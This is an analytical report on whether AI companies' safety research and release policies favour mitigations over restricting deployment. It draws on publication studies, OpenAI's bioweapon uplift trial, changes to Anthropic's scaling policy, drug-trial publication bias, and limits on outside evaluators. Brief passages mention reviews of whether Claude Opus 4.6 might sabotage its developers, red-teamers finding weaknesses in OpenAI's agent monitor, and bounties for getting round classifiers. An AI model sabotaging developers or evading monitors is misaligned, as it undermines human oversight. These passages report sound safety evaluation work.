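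The gap between company and university papers varies widely by subject. Medical terms appeared in about 0.6 per cent of company papers and 1.5 per cent of university papers, and the figures for misinformation were similar. Terms for a product's effects on its users, such as "sycophancy", "persuasion" and "addictive", appeared in about 0.4 per cent of each group's papers. Terms for accuracy, which includes made-up answers and coding errors, were more common in company papers, at 1.6 per cent against 0.8 per cent. This fits companies' incentive to make their products useful, since customers dislike a product that makes things up. Without the accuracy papers, the odds ratio would fall to a little over 0.5.

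Most of the papers on high-risk subjects are not safety research. The researchers classed only 26 per cent of the medical papers and 18 per cent of the finance papers as safety research. A paper about a model that helps hospitals write discharge notes would count as covering a high-risk subject, even if it recommended buying the model. A low company share of these papers may therefore mean that companies publish less on applications in general, not that they avoid studying harm.

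Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16 per cent against 12 per cent for the universities (an odds ratio of about 1.4). This weighs against the other result, but it too depends on what companies choose to publish. Suppose a company writes 100 papers, 10 of them on safety, and keeps half of the other 90 secret to protect its products. Safety would then make up 10 of its 55 published papers, or 18 per cent, without any extra safety research.

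Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety share appeared to have risen at OpenAI and fallen at Anthropic. Commenters replied that the count had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable. Finke accepted the first point and planned a second version. The second criticism is harder for outsiders to address, because publication counts cannot show what fraction of a company's effort goes into safety.

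Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives push companies towards testing and aligning models before release, and away from studying harm afterwards. That would be an agenda bias, but not necessarily a bias against restriction, because tests before release can give a company its best reason not to release a model. The dataset also contains little research on some mitigations, with only four papers on content moderation and filtering. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, although a company might disclose a worrying test result in one.

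### Safety research at conferences

A larger dataset from 2026 covers papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 onwards, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Its compilers used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by title and abstract, and it labelled 2,328 (4.2 per cent) as AI safety research. Interpretability was again prominent, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Policy and governance had 26, or 1.1 per cent of the safety papers.

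The data do not support blaming company money for the lack of policy research. The compilers searched the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations and funders, including the leading AI companies. They confirmed a link for only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could obtain. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper were counted twice, the three companies together would account for only a tenth of the safety papers.

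Some of the other papers may also have had industry funding. The list covered only particular organisations, the search covered only the start of the acknowledgements, and the compilers estimate that they missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. A professor with a grant from an unlisted company would appear to have no tie. A simpler explanation for much of the shortage is that the conferences mainly publish technical work on machine learning, so someone who has written a legal argument for delaying AI releases would normally send it elsewhere.

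*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports almost the same figure. It examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, including three conferences devoted to ethics and society. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 21 (1.0 per cent) mainly concerned policy and governance. The similar result is limited confirmation, because both datasets include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and both relied on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Silva and Oduro checked the labels against a second developer's model, which agreed on 98 per cent of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research.

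Silva and Oduro also found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only 0.8 per cent drew on systems in use and 0.4 per cent on audits. Ethics papers used deployed systems and audits much more often, at nearly 5 per cent each. This matters for restrictions on products already on sale, because evidence of harm to real users is hard to get from a benchmark.

The boundary between safety and ethics strongly affects these results. Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, centring it on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and put discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions under ethics. The ethics group contained 183 papers on governance and law, nearly nine times as many as the safety group had on policy and governance. A study giving a reason to stop police using facial recognition would probably fall under ethics, so a search of safety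 papers alone would miss it. Researchers in the two fields also mostly work separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

Companies look more prominent under a broader definition of safety research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, and lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford among the largest producers. The count deliberately includes anything close to safety, such as security, and ETO warns that its software makes mistakes.

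### Why topic counts cannot show a preference

None of these studies records whether a paper's findings imply a restriction. They code its topic, its methods or the stage of deployment it concerns, which are poor substitutes. A governance paper may argue that companies should regulate themselves, and an interpretability paper may show that nobody can yet tell whether a model is deceptive, which could be a reason to delay its release.

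Safety evaluations made up 11 per cent of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues collected, while evaluations of dangerous capabilities made up 2.4 per cent of the safety papers in the 2026 conference dataset. Companies may therefore publish proportionally more of the research most likely to justify a restriction, but the categories don't match exactly and the company figure rests on nine papers. More importantly, a test of whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon gets the same topic label whether the answer is yes or no, so these shares don't show how often the results supported a restriction.

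## How evaluations and release rules treat a dangerous finding

Whether a safety test finds a danger depends partly on its design. Design bias arises when researchers' choices, such as what to measure and whom to compare, make one answer more likely, even if they report everything accurately. If a test finds a danger, the company's own release rules largely determine whether it adds a safeguard, delays the model or withholds it.

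### How design can settle the answer

The choice of what to measure can make a mitigation look better than it is. When Twitter (now X) studied whether user-written notes could slow the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured how much engagement fell after a note appeared and found a meaningful drop. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. Had the researchers counted all sharing, they would have reached a very different conclusion.

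The choice of comparison also affects what an evaluation finds. A Facebook study reported a substantial fall in hate speech after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech had peaked across all platforms during the protests of 2020 and then declined, so the ban could have appeared to work even if it did nothing.

Studies of harm have the opposite problem. People who have never used a popular platform are hard to find, so researchers usually ask some users to leave for a few weeks and compare them with users who stay. Polarisation or depression that built up over years may not fade in that time. Those who leave also still live among users, like non-smokers in an office full of smokers. Such trials can therefore understate harm, just as the 16 Cities Study understated the harm of tobacco smoke by comparing the wrong groups.

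In the Meta studies described earlier, researchers applied a stricter statistical threshold to a possible effect on votes than to a benefit to well-being. Before correction, the effect on votes would have met the conventional threshold of 0.05, which Meta's researchers had used to show that Facebook increased turnout. Announcing a design in advance doesn't fully solve this, because a company can try several designs in private and announce the one most likely to give a convenient answer.

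The response to a non-significant result also depends on who has the burden of proof. Such a result means that chance could explain the data, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. If critics must prove harm, the product stays on sale, whereas if the company must prove safety, the result is a reason to hold the product back.

### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

An early test of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks shows how much the threshold and the burden of proof can matter. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of GPT-4, a model the company has long since surpassed. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other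 half to use GPT-4 as well.

Each participant attempted five tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students scored 0.25 points higher. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students.

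None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. Without a correction, 50 independent tests at 0.05 would produce at least one false alarm 92 per cent of the time, even if GPT-4 made no difference.

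But the correction makes real effects harder to find. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at 0.05 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance.

The most serious criticism of the correction, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, is that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the company had tested nothing else. Total accuracy was arguably the result that mattered most, and OpenAI could have made it the main outcome and treated the other comparisons as secondary. The company also raised the broader objection that its method relied on standard statistics, which mainly guard against false alarms, while a missed danger could do far more harm in a test meant to give early warning.

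The company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". The data don't support that upper limit, because a study able to detect only very large effects could easily miss a moderate one.

Other design choices made a danger easier to find. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests, and it trained participants in how to get useful answers. But the models had no tools for browsing or data analysis, sessions lasted at most five hours, and the students with GPT-4 lost time to its refusals. The tasks tested only whether people could find information, and someone with a good written plan might still fail in the laboratory.

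The study therefore resembles Meta's election research, which also applied a strict statistical correction when the possible finding was a harm. It is weaker evidence of a double standard, because it offers no comparison with an OpenAI study that used a looser threshold for a benefit. OpenAI also published the footnote that let readers challenge its conclusion.

Later assessments were more worrying. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the "High" risk level for biological weapons. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, OpenAI then put its ChatGPT Agent in that category because of a risk that it could meaningfully help novices. By this time OpenAI had moved towards acting on risks before they were proven, arguing that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding what safeguards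 were sufficient.

### Claude Opus 4 and the May 2025 safeguards

Several AI companies have written rules that link test results to releases. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the basic approach, in which a company names levels of risk in advance, commits to mitigations for each, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the mitigations are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development among the features of such policies.

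In May 2025 Anthropic applied its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The policy set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under this rule, inconclusive evidence such as OpenAI's in 2024 would not by itself have been enough to treat a model as safe.

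Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks that included acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. These results gave a reason not to release Opus 4 with the existing protections, though they did not prove that it was dangerous enough to need stronger ones.

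Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Separate models called classifiers check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The company pays outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and exempts some vetted customers from them. It also described more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which gives Anthropic more chance of noticing a theft. Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the old protections.

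After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model, Opus 4, whether or not tests showed that it needed them. It did this partly to gain experience with the safeguards, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This preparation was prudent, and it meant that a worrying test result need not delay the launch.

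Under the policy, if the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking more answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. When several interim measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least. If none were possible, it would withdraw the model until it met the standard. It would delete the weights if it could not protect them, and pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic wrote that these stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

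Anthropic also eased one of the standards in the month it first applied them. From 14 May 2025, its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that run a model. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a method of evading the safeguards than from theft of the model. The argument is plausible, but the change shows how much control a company has over a test it must pass.

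### What a crossed threshold now requires

Anthropic's commitments to pause have since become weaker. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which it announced in February (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

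Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares it with the 2025 version and with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which uses two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical.

| Policy | Safeguards | Delay or no release | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
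| Anthropic, May 2025 | Meet the standard set for each threshold, or use equivalent interim measures | Withdraw the model if neither is possible | Pause equally capable models until security is adequate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep or improve existing protections against weapons misuse, with further plans for other risks | Firm commitment only for models that can automate AI research, and only in some competitive situations | Same conditions as for release |
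| OpenAI | Reduce the risks sufficiently at High and Critical | No release at High until the safeguards are sufficient | Safeguards at Critical must also cover development |

Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay such a model if all competitors that have one have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. A model that could help novices make biological weapons would not trigger either commitment unless it could also automate AI research. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it.

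The company defends the change by arguing that a careful developer who stops alone may make the world less safe, because less careful companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force if competitors would continue. But almost any company could use it to justify continuing, including those the others worry about.

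The policy also changes the comparison Anthropic uses to judge danger. OpenAI's 2024 study measured how much GPT-4 added to what people could do with the internet alone. Anthropic may now consider how much risk its model adds to a world where other companies' models already exist, and this added risk shrinks as those models become more dangerous. The policy includes some protections against misuse of this reasoning. Anthropic must report when the absolute risk is high, describe what it has done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and an independent trust if the comparison plays a major role in a decision. For weapons that normally only a world-leading specialist could develop, Anthropic suggests comparing its model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, a baseline that stays fixed as other companies' models improve.

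The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has largely replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. The new policy has two advantages, though neither replaces a commitment to stop. It requires regular public reports on risk and, in some cases, outside review. Its softer rules might also make researchers more candid about internal test results, because reporting a crossed threshold would no longer risk halting the company's main business.

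OpenAI's rules still make release conditional on safeguards. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are needed, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company paused some training that summer and autumn,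 but it planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards. Versions of the model are now available to the public.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI now believes that companies should be required to document safety before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its early guidelines require less than a full safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

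The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set similar conditions. A model that reached a "critical capability level" could go on general release only after a company body had accepted a safety case for it. If the available mitigations fell short, the company might put deployment or development on hold. This was weaker than Anthropic's commitment at the time to pause in defined circumstances.

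### Do these rules restrict deployment?

One reading is that release rules lead companies to respond with mitigations to findings that could justify restricting deployment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules both call for better safeguards, even for the most dangerous capabilities they list. Under such a rule, the obvious next project for a company's researchers after a worrying test is to build the safeguard that will allow the launch. They have much less reason to study whether the product should exist or whether a long delay would do more good. Opus 4 and Astra both fit this account, and nobody had to suppress a finding in either case.

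A rule that forbids release until a safeguard works can also be read as a restriction. It meets the definition used here even if the safeguard eventually works. Drug regulators likewise bar a company from selling a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective enough, and few people would call that a bias towards mitigation. But a drug company can't approve its own application, whereas AI companies mostly write the thresholds, run the tests and judge the results themselves.

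Some evidence suggests that the conditions can delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors whether OpenAI's nonprofit is exercising its oversight, treats this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do so. These delays did restrict deployment, but a temporary delay tests a committee's independence much less than a model whose safeguards never become good enough would.

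Whether a release rule is better read as a limit on deployment or a promise of mitigation depends on what happens when a safeguard fails. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to withdraw the model if a safeguard against weapons risks failed, so on paper it restricted deployment. The 2026 policy has no equivalent commitment for those risks and is closer to a promise to keep mitigating them. OpenAI's rule still restricts deployment, but its strength depends on how much risk the company's leaders and board are willing to call "sufficiently minimized".

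The Opus 4 report contains a finding that implies restricting deployment, but a count of research by topic would miss it. Anthropic describes the worrying test results in about a page and spends most of the rest of the report on classifiers, access controls and security.

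## What companies publish and what they hold back

Anthropic published its worrying test results for Opus 4, but outsiders can't tell how many other results AI companies have withheld. In drug research, researchers have been able to count unpublished studies by using a regulator's files. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the trials of 12 antidepressants in the files of the FDA, the US regulator, with those published in journals.

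The FDA approved the drugs between 1987 and 2004, and its files covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues looked for a published article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter, before counting the trial as unpublished. The table compares the FDA's verdicts with the published results. "Questionable" trials were neither positive nor clearly negative.

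| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

As published, 48 of the 51 trials in print (94 per cent) favoured the drug, but the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51 per cent) positive. Unpublished trials explain about half of this gap, because 37 of the 51 published trials (73 per cent) would still have been positive if every article had matched the FDA's verdict. The rest comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. In each trial, the drug had not significantly outperformed placebo on the outcome the researchers chose in advance. Nine articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one.

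The drugs looked about a third more effective in the published articles than in the FDA's full set of trials (0.41 standard deviations better than placebo, against 0.31). Selective publication exaggerated the benefit, but the drugs still worked on average.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no independent trials for comparison, so their count shows publication bias in company research but not that independent researchers would have done better. The trials measured whether drugs worked, not whether they caused harm. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company that published the tests its filter passed but not those it failed, which would make the mitigation look more effective than it was.

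A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, added 31 trials of newer antidepressants, for a total of 105. Companies had published 52 of the 53 positive trials but only 25 of the 52 negative or questionable ones. Ten of those 25 became positive in print because their authors omitted or switched outcomes, and another five had abstracts that described the treatment as effective, so a busy doctor would have recognised only ten of the 52 as failures.

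### Why nobody can make the same count for AI

The count was possible because drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. Each trial's protocol states in advance how the researchers will collect and analyse the data. The company must later report the results of that analysis and give the raw data to the FDA's statisticians to check. The register shows which trials took place, even if no journal mentions them. Readers can also compare an article with the trial's protocol to see whether it replaced a disappointing outcome with a better one.

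No AI regulator is known to hold a comparable list. An AI company can run a safety study, dislike the result and start again without telling anyone outside. AI experiments would also be harder to register. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and months of work, while a researcher can test a chatbot in an afternoon, reword the questions and test it again the same day. A register would need a rule for which of those attempts counted as a study.

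Outsiders therefore depend on leaks, lawsuits and former employees, who have given detailed accounts of disputes at Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* covered the models' energy use, the prejudices they pick up from training data and people's tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. It urged developers to weigh these risks before building larger models, which comes close to recommending a restriction, though on development more than deployment.

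Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the employees' names from it. She said she would agree if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and offered to arrange a departure date if it refused. Google ended her employment immediately. The company said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said she had been fired.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, defended the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it overlooked relevant research, such as recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Part of Google's objection was therefore that a paper on risks had said too little about mitigations.

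That can be a fair criticism of a literature review. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that the company had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of their literature reviews. The dispute is good evidence that Google gave this paper unusual scrutiny. An academic conference still accepted the paper, which came out in March 2021, and the dispute probably made it much better known.

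That December, Reuters reported that Google had introduced a wider policy earlier in the year, a review of "sensitive topics". It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis or bias in Google's own services. Google explained internally that seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

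In at least three cases, according to Reuters, reviewers asked authors not to show Google's technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see next on sites such as YouTube. A draft had warned that these systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version instead described how they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity. This is stronger evidence of suppression than the Gebru case, because Reuters could compare the text before and after the review.

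### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company suppressing research on child safety. The Washington Post reported that Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment, about six weeks after former employee Frances Haugen's leaks became public in 2021. The company suggested that researchers describe their findings in vaguer terms or involve lawyers, which could keep their communications confidential in a lawsuit.

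One of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn, had studied Meta's virtual reality products. In an interview in Germany, a teenager said that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a manager ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their notes of what the teenager had said. Sattizahn and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month.

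Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. It called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative, and said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division. The privacy argument might explain why Meta deleted a recording, but not why it advised researchers to write vaguely. The number of approved studies does not show what they found or how many Meta published.

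Court filings that became public two months later described an experiment with a clearer result. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to study the effects of stopping Facebook use. According to the filings, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed.

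The flaw could be real, since participants who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. But Meta also published or used flawed studies when the results were favourable, such as the internal well-being study that accepted a looser statistical threshold. To judge Meta's explanation, outsiders would need to know whether the company dropped flawed studies with reassuring results just as readily.

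### Publication rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some said the company was especially reluctant to release papers that revealed innovations competitors could use, or that made its Gemini model look worse than other companies' models.

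The company had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, reportedly because publishing it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to the company told the newspaper that the company did not block research on security flaws and routinely published such work under a responsible disclosure policy. Google DeepMind said it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish.

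WIRED's December 2025 report about OpenAI is the most relevant to the question of mitigations and restrictions. Four people told the magazine that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One who left, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

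After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on problems. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous and said the company had expanded it, including by hiring its first chief economist.

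Kwon's view is reasonable for a company that can act on the problems it finds. But if researchers may publish a problem only alongside a solution, the public will hear about problems that mitigations can address sooner than about the rest. WIRED's sources described a disagreement about the team's purpose. Their accounts do not establish that OpenAI adopted such a rule, or how many findings it held back.

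### Secrets and unwelcome results

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish. A paper that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers, and one that explains how to train a better model could help competitors. One way to tell these reasons from suppression is to ask whether the company would have published the same study if the result had been favourable. By this test, a reluctance to publish comparisons that Gemini loses looks like suppression, while an embargo on every strategic paper does not, because it applies whatever the result.

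A company can usually disclose that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. Concern about attackers therefore justifies withholding the method, but rarely the fact that the safeguard failed.

Neither test works as well for commercial secrets. A company may withhold evidence of a danger even if it doesn't want to hide the danger, because the best evidence of how powerful its next model will be often comes from commercial secrets such as its computing power and training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both as information the company cannot share publicly. The company's answer is to show such information to outside evaluators, who can publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

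### What outside evaluators may publish

An evaluator's contract can let the company block a report, remove passages from it, or delay it, perhaps until after the company has released the model. Readers may never learn that the company used any of these rights unless the contract lets the evaluator tell them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators considerable freedom in September 2026. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people who knew about the companies' negotiations as saying that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two AI companies at once.

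On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR laptops, office space and similar access to internal tools to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. METR can tell readers about the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but it can't reveal what they cover.

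In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's terms for four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Access much like that of the company's own risk staff | An agreed scope for each assessor |
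| Veto | None | None announced; assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls within them | Confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may ask for one |
| Telling readers about cuts | METR may describe the cuts and criticise them | In October, OpenAI said reviewers could mention large cuts |

As written, Anthropic's terms give an evaluator more freedom. "Confidential information" could cover almost anything inside a company, while a list of categories gives METR a basis for disputing a redaction that seems wrong. OpenAI's right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, although an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find a request hard to refuse. OpenAI's use of four assessors is an advantage, because a company would find it harder to discourage all four from publishing the same bad news.

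### How the redactions worked in practice

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's development of new AI. It was METR's first large assessment under close access to Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

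METR says Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment. That is far broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have come under a separate agreement, but anyone who had read only the October announcement would have expected to see more of the evidence.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a conclusion that a company might prefer to keep private.

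METR was also able to check Anthropic's public statements against a private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under 2x and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly be higher than 2x. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

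The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, and Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the statement left out how close the figure was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. People who read only the public version could not have noticed these omissions, just as doctors could not tell from a journal article that its authors had replaced the main outcome.

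In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, METR (2026) had already assessed the scope of the company's redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. That May, METR (2026) concluded that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish this.

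OpenAI has also allowed criticism. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the cuts changed neither the evaluation's conclusions nor its tone. He thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review the document because METR had not intended it as formal oversight. METR has also publicly reported that in October 2026 one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

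METR's reputation may have helped it get these terms. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. A company's corrections can improve a report, since a new evaluator can misread a test. But the right of approval in effect lets Anthropic veto reports by the evaluators in the weakest position to object.

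Another problem is that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has its own reason to dislike findings that would restrict deployment. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

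### How far the leaks support the claim

The leaks show that managers at some technology companies have softened or discouraged unwelcome research, but not how often. Reuters found at least three Google papers whose authors came under pressure to be more positive. That month, a Google executive said the company's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three in 200 is 1.5 per cent, but the true rate could be much higher, because Reuters could report only the cases it learned about. It also could not count studies that researchers never proposed because they expected a reviewer to object.

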